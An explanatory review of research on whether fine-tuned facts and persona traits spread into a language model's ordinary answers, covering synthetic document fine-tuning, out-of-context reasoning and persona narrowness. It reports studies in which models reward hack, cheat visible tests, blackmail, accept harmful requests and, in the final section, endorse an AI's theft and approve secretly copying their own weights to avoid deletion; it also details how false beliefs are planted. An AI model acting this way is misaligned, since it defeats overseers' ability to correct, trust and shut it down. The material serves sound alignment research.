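# Do Facts and Persona Traits Learned in Fine-Tuning Appear in a Model's Ordinary Answers?

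## What it means for learned content to appear without its cue

Fine-tuning is further training that a developer gives a language model after it has learned to predict text in general. It can teach the model a new fact, such as the result of an election, or a trait, meaning a disposition that can show in many answers, such as flattery or a playful tone. The training examples often share a fixed feature, called a cue, such as an instruction at the top, a character's name or a topic. After training, the model may produce the learned content only when the cue is present, or it may also produce it in ordinary answers, when the cue is absent. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) got both results from the same training data by changing only the instruction in front of each example.

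### Fine-tuning, system prompts and personas

In pre-training, a chat model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting a story or a forum thread well requires some model of the people in it, so a pre-trained model can continue text in the voice of many characters. In post-training, developers then train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the assistant replies the way they want.

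They do this in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a written reply, and training raises the probability of that reply. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, or a second model trained on people's preferences between replies. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this second method reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard recipe in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) begins with supervised instruction tuning and ends with reinforcement learning. A supervised example teaches a behaviour directly, while a reward can strengthen a behaviour only after the model has produced it.

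Many experiments on this subject freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, because this takes far fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so some results from adapters may not hold for full fine-tuning.

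A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* says that the company's Claude apps start every conversation with one, which gives current information about the company's products and encourages certain behaviours. Updates to that text do not apply to the API, through which other developers' software calls the model. Those developers can write their own system prompts, which can be very short. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python."

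The default assistant is the character a chat model shows when no system prompt tells it to be anyone else. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the product of post-training. Lu and colleagues sampled it by asking each of 240 questions five times, once under each of four neutral system prompts (one was "Respond as yourself") and once with no system prompt. A persona is any consistent character or pattern of behaviour that a model can take on, with or without a name. The default assistant is one persona, and Lu and colleagues used system prompts to elicit 275 other roles, including *gamer* and *oracle*.

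An empty system prompt and a bland one are different inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat "You are a helpful assistant" as a separate training setting from having no system message. A rate measured under the bland prompt is a good but uncertain estimate of the rate in the default assistant.

### Information in the prompt and information in the weights

A model might answer a question about the weather in German because the prompt tells it to use German. It might also do so because its training data included the sentence "The Pangolin AI answers in German" and the prompt asks it to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning any language. The output is the same in both cases, but only the second is evidence about what training did. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) built their experiments in *Taken out of context* on invented chatbots like Pangolin.

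In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the context window, the text the model has in front of it. One of Evans's examples is naming the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born, with no intermediate steps. Evans notes that other definitions exist. The relevant notion here is out-of-context generalization, in which training data affects a model's answers to prompts that neither contain that data nor resemble it on the surface.

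Training data can demonstrate a behaviour, or it can only describe a behaviour or a fact. To make demonstrations of one trait, Zhao and colleagues had a model answer 10,000 user messages under an instruction always to include the word "Goblin", and kept the replies that complied. In synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses descriptions, developers train a model on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true, with no examples of the model acting on it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 such documents for each claim, including mock academic papers, news articles and textbook passages.

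A model trained on demonstrations is tested on more of what it practised, while a model trained on descriptions has to turn a statement into conduct, which is harder. Berglund and colleagues found that even their smallest models could learn to recall what a chatbot was supposed to do, but small models improved much less at doing it. Correct recall of a description is therefore weak evidence that it will affect anything else the model writes.

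### Levels of appearance for a fact

One of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues planted was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, where the true figure is about 350°F. It could appear in the model's answers in three ways:

- **Recall when asked.** A user asks about baking temperatures and gets the planted figure.
- **Use when relevant.** A user asks for something else on which the fact bears. Slocum and colleagues asked for the code of a smart oven and for a web page with a recipe. They also asked for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and so, indirectly, on how hot they run.
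- **Intrusion where irrelevant.** The planted fact comes up in an answer on which it has no bearing. Slocum and colleagues found their models too ready to do this unless they took two precautions. They put a tag at the head of each synthetic document, and they mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Developers normally teach a model a fact only so that it will use the fact when relevant, and intrusion is a fault. The two may have a common origin. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue from experiments on five language models that training leads a model to associate concepts whether or not one causes the other. The association produces a correct inference if the concepts are causally linked and a false one if they are not. If they are right, a developer should not expect to get relevant use entirely without intrusion.

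Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measure intrusion at the level of single words and call it priming. They train a model on a short passage that contains a keyword, then compare the keyword's probability before and after in unrelated sentences:

priming score = average over test sentences of [ P(keyword) after training ÷ P(keyword) before training ]

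One passage contained the fanciful claim that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in sentences about countries or jobs, where no colour belonged.

A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100, but a user would still almost never see it. Sun and colleagues checked that words with higher probabilities appear more often in generated text, but the ratio alone does not show how often.

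### Levels of appearance for a trait

For a trait, each level is a setting in which the trait can appear. Suppose every training example for the goblin habit had a system prompt casting the model as a nerdy, playful mentor. If the model mentions goblins when answering new questions under that prompt, it has learned the habit. If it mentions them when the system prompt asks for a world-weary detective, the habit has spread to another persona. If it mentions them with no system prompt, the habit has spread to the default assistant.

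Topic is a separate dimension. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. A study can test one dimension without testing the other. Zhao and colleagues trained sycophancy on questions about greatest common divisors, in which the user proposed a correct answer and the assistant praised it. They then tested the model on the same kind of question, but with the user proposing a wrong answer. Their sycophancy figures are therefore evidence about spread across system prompts, but hardly any evidence about spread across topics.

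What counts as spread also depends on the training setting. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests with no system prompt present. The default assistant's 100% acceptance rate shows only that the training worked, because the default assistant was the training setting. The model still accepted 26.2% of the requests under a system prompt that told it to refuse them, and this is the evidence of spread.

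Facts and traits are hard to compare because they have different opportunities to appear. Researchers often choose a trait that is easy to count, such as a particular word or bold type. Such a trait is a marker, and it can appear in any answer. For example, one of the goblin training examples mentions goblins in reply to a question about the time in Perth, where the baking temperature of a cake would be irrelevant. If goblins appeared in 40% of the answers to a thousand everyday questions and the planted temperature in 0.1%, the gap might show only that few people ask about cakes. A fair rate for the use of a fact counts only the questions to which the fact is relevant, and a fair rate for intrusion counts only the others. Sycophancy falls between a marker and a fact, since it needs a user who is wrong or hoping for praise.

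Scoring rules also affect the count. Slocum and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer fitted the planted claim or the true one, and they dropped answers that fitted neither clearly. On open-ended questions about events after the model's training cutoff, the original model declined to answer about half the time, and the fine-tuned model declined 20% of the time. The rates reported for these events exclude those refusals.

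### Narrowness

Zhao and colleagues use a single number for how closely a behaviour keeps to its training prompt. Let B(t) be the rate of the behaviour when the fine-tuned model answers test questions under its training prompt *t*, and let B(p₁) to B(pₙ) be the rates under *n* other prompts. Then:

narrowness = B(t) − [ B(p₁) + B(p₂) + … + B(pₙ) ] ÷ n

The average leaves out any prompt that explicitly asks for the behaviour, since compliance there would reveal nothing about spread.

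For example, an invented model might show a trait in 60% of answers under its training prompt, and in 50%, 40% and 30% under three other prompts. The average of those three is 40%, so narrowness is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. Narrowness would be 60 points if the trait appeared only under the training prompt, and 0 if it appeared equally often under all four.

A low narrowness score means broad spread only if the model learned the behaviour. Suppose that training mostly fails, and the rates are 3% under the training prompt and 2%, 1% and 3% under other prompts. Narrowness is then 1 point, far lower than in the first example, but only because the model barely learned the behaviour. This is why the rates matter as well as the difference, and Zhao and colleagues attach the same condition to their own measure. When they trained Qwen3-4B under "You are a helpful assistant" to cheat on coding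 tasks by satisfying only the visible tests, it cheated 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under others. Narrowness was −0.5 points, which does indicate broad spread because the model had learned to cheat. In another set of their runs, the rate of goblin mentions was 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere, so the behaviour was almost entirely confined to the training prompt.

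The second term averages over several settings, which hides the result for the default assistant, only one of those settings. If the 30% in the invented example came from the test with no system prompt, then the figure for ordinary answers is 30%, and the narrowness of 20 does not show this.

### Two controls

Each of these rates means little without the corresponding rate for the untrained model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning in question. If the untrained model in the invented example already showed the trait in 30% of answers under every prompt, then training added 30 percentage points under the training prompt and 20, 10 and 0 points under the other three. Narrowness is still 20 points, but the average gain under the other prompts is only a third of the gain under the training prompt, while their average raw rate is two thirds of the training prompt's.

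The untrained model has to be tested under the same prompts, because a prompt alone can produce a behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B accepted none of the harmful requests with no system prompt, but 76.1% of them under a prompt that told it to be malicious. Facts need the same check, because some of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues planted concerned events after the model's training cutoff, and many of these were plausible enough that the untrained model already leaned towards them. Berglund and colleagues' untrained model scored 2% on tasks whose descriptions it had not been trained on, and they treated a score of 6% after one unsuccessful training method as probable noise. In a later experiment, they used a stricter comparison with a second model that had the same training except for the descriptions of the relevant chatbot.

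The other control is to test the trained model under a different persona's prompt. The research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* shows why this is needed. The training documents say that Qwen3, a model made by Alibaba, believes chlorine gas is safe, when it is actually harmful. If the trained model then calls chlorine safe, training may have changed what it asserts about chlorine in general, or the model may be reproducing an error that the documents attribute to one character. To find out which, the researchers asked the same questions under the prompt "You are Qwen3, a large language model created by Alibaba Cloud" and under a matching sentence about Claude and Anthropic. If the false answer appears only under the Qwen3 prompt, it belongs to the Qwen3 persona. An empty system prompt is a weaker control, because a Qwen model may well identify itself as Qwen without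 being told to.

The comparison still leaves some doubt because, as the note acknowledges, a bare statement of identity may work as an implicit instruction to play that character. The second control also does not replace the first. When the planted error was that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the false claim appeared as often under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen prompts. The claim may have spread to another persona, but it is also a famous misconception that the model must have seen in pre-training. Only the untrained model's answers can show how often the claim appeared before fine-tuning.

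## Training on written descriptions of a behaviour

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, and fine-tuned language models only on descriptions of them. They then tested the models with 100 questions per chatbot. Each prompt named a chatbot and included a question for it, and the model scored a point if its reply fitted that chatbot's description. For Pangolin, any answer in German counted. The models were from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families, which are now very old, and all were base models, meaning they had pre-training but no post-training.

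### Results for the seven chatbots

Berglund and colleagues first trained the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters (weights), on 300 identical copies of each description. Its accuracy did not rise clearly above the untrained model's 2%. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 different ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Training on these paraphrases raised accuracy to 17%.

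Adding three more chatbots to the training data, with sample replies as well as descriptions, raised accuracy further. The sample replies let the model learn that a description predicts how a chatbot behaves. These three chatbots never appeared in the test. With 50 sample replies for each of them and one particular wording of the test prompt, the four GPT-3 models scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, in order of size. Sample replies without paraphrases did not raise accuracy above the untrained model's.

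These averages hide very uneven results. In the same setting, the smallest and largest GPT-3 models scored as follows:

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60% | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 0% | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's international calling code | 0% | 60% |
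| Narwhal | Gives the sentiment of the input | 10% | 10% |
| Kakapo | Extracts a name from the input | 0% | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Most of the smallest model's score comes from Quokka, the easiest case because the descriptions include the phrase the chatbot should produce. A model that succeeded only on Quokka would average 14%, so the 17% for paraphrases alone may reflect little beyond success on Quokka. Most of the improvement with model size comes from Raccoon and Aardvark. Some of that improvement reflects general ability at the tasks, since smaller models did worse even with the description in the prompt.

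### Why paraphrases matter

Berglund and colleagues also varied the share of paraphrases while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy was about 0% with no paraphrases, but was already significantly higher than the untrained model's when paraphrases made up a tenth of the data.

A model can reproduce a repeated sentence by memorising its words, but what it learns this way may be of little use in other sentences. For example, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on a sentence that gave an invented man's name and then the town where he was mayor. When a prompt gave the town and office first, the model did not predict the name. Paraphrases help because some put the name before the behaviour and others put it after. But the chatbot tests gave the name first, so word order cannot fully explain why paraphrases help.

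*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) points to overfitting, in which a model fits its training text so closely that it does worse on anything else. Repeating a source text improved performance up to about 20 exposures, then performance fell sharply. Paraphrasing the text prevented this drop in models with at least 7 billion parameters but was slightly harmful at 1 billion. The unsuccessful chatbot run used 300 copies of each description and up to five passes through the data, and one pass did better than five.

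Large batches also prevented the collapse, probably because each weight update then draws on more general text. With a batch size of 1,024, paraphrasing gave no consistent improvement. These tests measured knowledge of facts, so the results may not apply to whether a model acts on a description. If they do, paraphrasing is only one of several ways to stop a model from memorising a sentence word for word. Berglund and colleagues called paraphrasing necessary and sufficient, but only in their own setup.

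It is also unclear how many paraphrases a developer needs. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which five variants of each fact were enough. That result is about learning facts, and getting a model to act on a description may take more variants.

### One-step and two-step links

In the tests above, the model only has to link the chatbot's name to its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues also ran a two-step version, in which the prompt referred to Pangolin only as the AI assistant of Latent, an invented company. Some training documents linked Latent to Pangolin and others linked Pangolin to German, but none mentioned both Latent and German.

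The best model scored 9%. Under one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the questions for Pangolin in German, which is hard to explain unless they combined the two facts. Scores on the other six behaviours were mostly close to zero. Under a different wording, as the table shows, the same family of models never answered in German, even when the prompt named Pangolin. These results are good evidence that a two-step link can work, but very little evidence of how often it does.

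Two-step links remain difficult for much newer models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a person's year of birth. Every model scored at least 99.1% when the question needed one step. When the answer depended on a second person whom the question did not mention, only models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), reached about 50%. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied a case closer to Pangolin's, in which the linking item appears in no two-step training example. A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, answered almost none of these questions correctly.

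A model can therefore know both facts and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that a model often retrieves the linking item correctly but then fails to use it in its later layers. All these tests require the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. A model allowed to do so could recall Pangolin first and then German, so the limit may matter less for current assistants that reason before they answer.

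The one-step and two-step tests are limited evidence about ordinary answers because their prompts contain a cue. The one-step prompts include the chatbot's name, and the two-step prompts include the name of its maker. Neither test measures how often a model answers in German when the prompt mentions no chatbot. These base models also had no default assistant that training could have changed.

### Descriptions that conflict with examples

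*Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) used a setup closer to an ordinary assistant. The model was Llama-2 7B Chat, which has had post-training, and its system prompt was bland and named no character. The training examples showed the assistant refusing to give medical advice, for instance about an infected ear, but helping with objects such as a broken chair. Separate statements recommended answering questions about certain body parts that were missing from the examples. The model could then either refuse questions about those body parts, as it did in the examples, or answer them, as the statements recommended.

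Replies that gave advice began with "Sure" and refusals began with "Sorry", so Meinke and Evans compared the probabilities of these two words in a model that had seen the statements and in one that had seen only the examples:

effect = log [ P(Sure) ÷ P(Sorry) ] with statements − log [ P(Sure) ÷ P(Sorry) ] without statements

Meinke and Evans reversed the sign where a statement recommended refusal, so a positive number always means a shift in the direction described. The average effect was 0.58 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.94. They describe this as a rise in the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 3%. But by the formula, 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise 1% to slightly less than 2%. With either figure, the assistant would still refuse nearly every time.

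Another experiment tested the effect of model size with a different task, writing short profiles of teachers. In some runs, 80% of the European teachers in the examples were male, while a statement claimed that nearly all teachers in one European country that didn't appear in the examples were women. The statement shifted the GPT-3 models by 0.31, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.52 nats, in order of size. Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters shifted by 1.46 and 0.99 nats. Model family seems to have mattered more than size, unlike in the chatbot experiments.

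Meinke and Evans tested whether the models had simply associated a country's name with the word "female". When they asked for teachers from the country's capital without naming the country, the largest GPT-3 model still shifted by 0.31 nats. When they replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words such as "men" and "women", it shifted by 0.35 nats. Simple word matching therefore explains at most part of the effect. The effect is small, but the models were also trained on examples that contradicted the statements, and descriptions might have more influence without such examples.

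### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of a request, such as overwriting the test that grades a program. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) had a model write two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's assistant, one saying that Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance and the other saying that it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length but contain no demonstrations of it.

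Hu and colleagues trained several pre-trained models on one set or the other. They then gave the models tasks with a slight incentive to cheat, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. A second model judged whether each response met a criterion for reward hacking, which in this case was exaggerating the phone's features or playing down its faults. The rates for the two most capable models were:

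| Model | Before the documents | After "always hacks" | After "never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Two of the less capable models did not follow this pattern. In one, the "always hacks" documents produced no increase, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why. In the other, which often failed to stay on task, the "never hacks" documents produced no decrease.

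The "never hacks" documents also raised the share of XL's responses that reasoned explicitly about maximising reward, from 0.5% to 2.2%. It was 7.3% after the "always hacks" documents. The increase is probably because some of the "never hacks" documents discuss maximising reward, claiming that following the user's intent is the best way to do it. A description can evidently make a model reason about a subject more often even when it makes the associated behaviour rarer.

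The two training sets were very large, at 92 million and 150 million tokens, although most of the change came within the first 59 million. All of this text also came at the end of pre-training. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the claims artificially salient, so a few descriptions scattered through ordinary pre-training data might have a much smaller effect.

### How much survives later training

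Hu and colleagues next put the Haiku models through realistic post-training, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This removed the increase in the most harmful behaviours, except that after one form of reinforcement learning, deceptive reasoning was still at 1.5%, compared with 0.1% without the "always hacks" documents. Another of these behaviours, attempting to overwrite a grading test, was already rare before the realistic post-training, at 0.09% of cases after the documents and minimal training in answer format.

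Milder effects sometimes lasted. Reward hacking remained slightly higher after every kind of post-training, though some of these differences may be noise. The reduction in hacking from the "never hacks" documents persisted through reinforcement learning but not supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because only reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies. They applied the two methods separately and expect a production pipeline using both to remove more of these effects.

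Anthropic later reported a more durable effect from documents that describe good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have. In a test where a model could blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The benefit may have lasted because this training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, whereas normal post-training works against a description of Claude as a cheat. However, this does not explain why supervised fine-tuning erased the effect of the "never hacks" documents.

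Descriptions can also make a model learn a behaviour faster when later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B a small reward for positive film reviews and a much larger one for answering in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin, a chatbot that answers in German, answered in German 88% of the time after 500 steps of this reward training. A model trained without those descriptions never learned to earn the larger reward. The rewards also made the first model tend to answer in German under other chatbots' names, although the descriptions had tied German to Pangolin.

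Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar head start in GPT-4o. They trained the model on descriptions of an invented chatbot, Axolotl, that uses words beginning with vowels, then on replies in which such words were more and more common. After four rounds of training on the replies, half the words in its answers began with vowels. A model that had not been trained on the descriptions needed seven rounds to reach that level. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no significant benefit from the descriptions.

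### The default assistant or a named character

The reward-hacking experiment cannot show whether descriptions change the default assistant or only a character that the prompt names, because Claude is both a named character and the default assistant of Anthropic's models. The invented chatbots provide a cleaner test. Imran and colleagues measured the vowel habit without a system message, and the model trained on descriptions of Axolotl differed significantly from the other model only from the fourth round of examples onwards. The descriptions alone seem to have had little effect on ordinary answers.

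The chatbots' names appeared more readily in the model's answers than Axolotl's habit did. In another test, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin, Axolotl and a third bot, Albatross, then asked it what it was called and how it behaved. It called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when the conversation contained no German replies, and at least 84% of the time when it contained one or more. This inference from behaviour to name failed for the other two bots, and for GPT-4o mini. The 49% suggests that training had affected what the assistant claimed about itself, although being asked its name was an obvious cue to use one of the names it had just learned.

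Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model on documents describing an invented X100 model family that adds the sign § to an answer when it believes it is being evaluated. On real user conversations, the model added the sign to 14.8% of its answers when the prompt identified it as an X100 and to 7.7% when the prompt did not. Later training had also included examples of the sign, so these rates may not be due to the documents alone.

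Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *Alignment Pretraining*, that written descriptions can affect how a model behaves as an unnamed assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and made about 1% of the text synthetic documents about how AI systems behave in high-stakes situations. The test prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, and each question offered a harmful action and an acceptable one. Without the synthetic documents, the model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. This rose to 51% with documents about badly behaved AIs and fell to 9% with documents about well-behaved ones.

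This effect is much larger than in the other experiments, but the test was easier to influence. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and for each question the training data included thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. Tice and colleagues therefore held back a second set of questions with no matching documents. On these, the documents about well-behaved AIs still reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%, while the documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference. So only the improvement clearly extended to situations the documents didn't describe.

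The improvement also persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without synthetic documents. It also chose the harmful action less often when there was no system prompt. These documents described AI systems in general, so a description evidently does not have to name the assistant to change its behaviour. But it probably does have to describe the assistant or a group that includes it, which the descriptions of Pangolin, a German-speaking bot, did not do.

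Even a model trained on descriptions of the right character may apply them only partly to the assistant. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the documents about Claude's constitution, then asked them about values and beliefs in two ways, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and got different answers. The difference remained when they added chat examples in which the assistant answered in line with the constitution. They also found it in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released.

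## Planting facts and looking for them in other answers

A description of Pangolin is about one chatbot, so a model can learn it and have no reason to change its ordinary answers. But a model that takes a fact about cakes or golf to be true should use it whenever the subject comes up. Slocum and colleagues tested this by planting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model made by Meta.

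### How to plant a fact

Their version of synthetic document fine-tuning has five steps:

1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios. Its description includes an invented economist, a study of 14 million trades and a mechanism in the brain.
2. A language model lists types of document that such a world would contain, proposes specific documents of each type and then writes them. The average length is about 500 tokens.
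3. A language model criticises each document and revises it.
4. The researchers add the tag and the ordinary web pages that limit intrusion. Training ignores errors in predicting the tag, so the model learns to read it but not to write it.
5. They train a low-rank adapter to predict all this text, as in pre-training. The 40,000 documents for one claim contain about 20 million tokens, and cost about $80 to write with one of Anthropic's small models.

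The first step matters because a false claim has consequences that thousands of separately written documents could easily disagree about. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, a year might have a different length. Slocum and colleagues varied the documents and found that matching the description and stating the claim directly mattered much more than realism. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or missing. A model typically began to answer in line with a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

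Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts had produced them. Paraphrases of the description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim, but varied documents did much better on questions that involved it only indirectly. Paraphrases were enough for Berglund and colleagues' models to do more than memorise a sentence, but a model seems to need more than paraphrases to connect a fact with the rest of what it has learned.

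### Recall and relevant use

Slocum and colleagues tested relevant use in three ways. They set practical tasks, such as the smart oven's code. They asked about direct consequences of a claim without mentioning the claim, for example what heat-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few assumed quantities. In one, the claim about gravity affected the model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

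Models trained on the documents used most of the claims in all three kinds of test. They also gave the planted answer to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. These results are much stronger evidence of generalization than recall alone, because the tests look nothing like the training documents.

The topic was still a strong cue in some of these tests. In one, a user wanted to improve a trading algorithm, and the model built the Fibonacci theory into its plan and cited the invented economist. But the user had already mentioned that traders cluster their orders around certain percentage levels, which is very close to the planted claim. The results show that a model uses a planted fact when the prompt leads towards it. They are weaker evidence that it does so when the connection is real but hard to notice.

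The simpler of two comparison methods is to state the false claim in a system prompt. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. The chosen prompts worked about as well as the documents on all three tests of relevant use.

The other method, direct weight editing, mostly failed. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which treats part of the network as a store of paired items and links a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, to a new object, such as 450°F. AlphaEdit needs short statements, so they split each description into single-sentence claims. If the sentences had too little context, the model could not join the edits into a coherent story, but if they had too much, the edits became tied to the surrounding words as well as to the subject. More edits per claim did not help. AlphaEdit might work better for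 a single simple fact than for these detailed stories.

### Survival under challenge

A system prompt and a set of training documents may produce the same answer about cakes, but the answer from the prompt is easier to change. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the rate of planted answers only slightly in models trained on documents, but substantially in models that had the claim in their prompt. When a second model argued against the claim for four turns, the prompted models often conceded, while the document-trained models usually kept defending it and some tried to persuade the other model.

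More reasoning did not consistently reduce the rate of planted answers either. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason before it answers, and told it to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning. The researchers suggest that training a model to reason may give it little practice in questioning its own factual beliefs.

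Slocum and colleagues tested whether the document-trained models were only playing along with their training documents. They told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that a false claim was true. It did this well when asked ordinary questions about the claim, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The document-trained models still treated the claim as true under the same instruction, so they were probably not just pretending.

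However, telling a model during training to pretend that a claim is true can keep the claim out of its ordinary answers. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called a claim false and told the model to pretend otherwise, and the assistant then asserted the claim. When they removed the system prompt, the model no longer asserted it. Warnings in training documents were much less effective. Even when every document began by stating that its purpose was to make a language model believe something false, the model learned all but the most implausible claims.

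Slocum and colleagues think the instruction to pretend makes the model learn the fact as part of a role, leaving its normal character unchanged. The same instruction only partly prevented learning when it was placed at the start of documents instead of conversations. Still, the result shows that the default assistant does not automatically absorb a fact from fine-tuning, even though the fact concerns no particular character.

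### Truth probes and the claims that failed

Slocum and colleagues also looked for the planted claims in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a text. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. They trained the probe on general knowledge, then tested it on pairs of statements, one with the planted claim and one with the correct fact. A pair counted as a success only if the probe labelled the planted claim true and the correct fact false.

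By this measure, documents and system prompts both worked for most claims. But the prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged, so passing this probe is not good evidence of a lasting belief.

A stricter probe gave a different result. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. It could pick out most of the planted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones:

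| Type of claim | Example | Does the belief survive challenge? | Does the stricter probe detect it as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Mostly |
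| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The model may still believe a claim that the probe detects. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on this difference.

Models trained on the obvious falsehoods also behaved inconsistently. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. The best predictor of failure was how low a probability the untrained model gave the false answer in a multiple-choice question, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Training instilled the claims at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones.

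### A planted fact about the moral status of AI

A planted fact can pass most of these tests and still have little effect on the model's behavior. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about an invented research consortium. In the documents, the consortium finds in 2027 that advanced "long-horizon" AI agents, which have persistent memory, are moral persons. The model scored highly on Slocum and colleagues' measures of belief.

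The researcher then asked 50 questions about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user and called it fair pay for degrading work. The trained model sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, up from almost none before training. Putting the consortium's findings in the untrained model's prompt had a larger effect. The researcher guesses that the trained model needed a cue, such as the date 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon", which most of the questions did not contain.

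In longer conversations, the trained model's behavior also depended on the topic. In interviews about AI welfare, it argued that it was a moral person, although the documents gave that status to only eleven advanced systems. In one interview it approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. But in five other scenarios, most of them set in workplaces, it behaved much like the untrained model, even though the planted fact was clearly relevant to one of them, a request to delete the memory of a long-running AI service.

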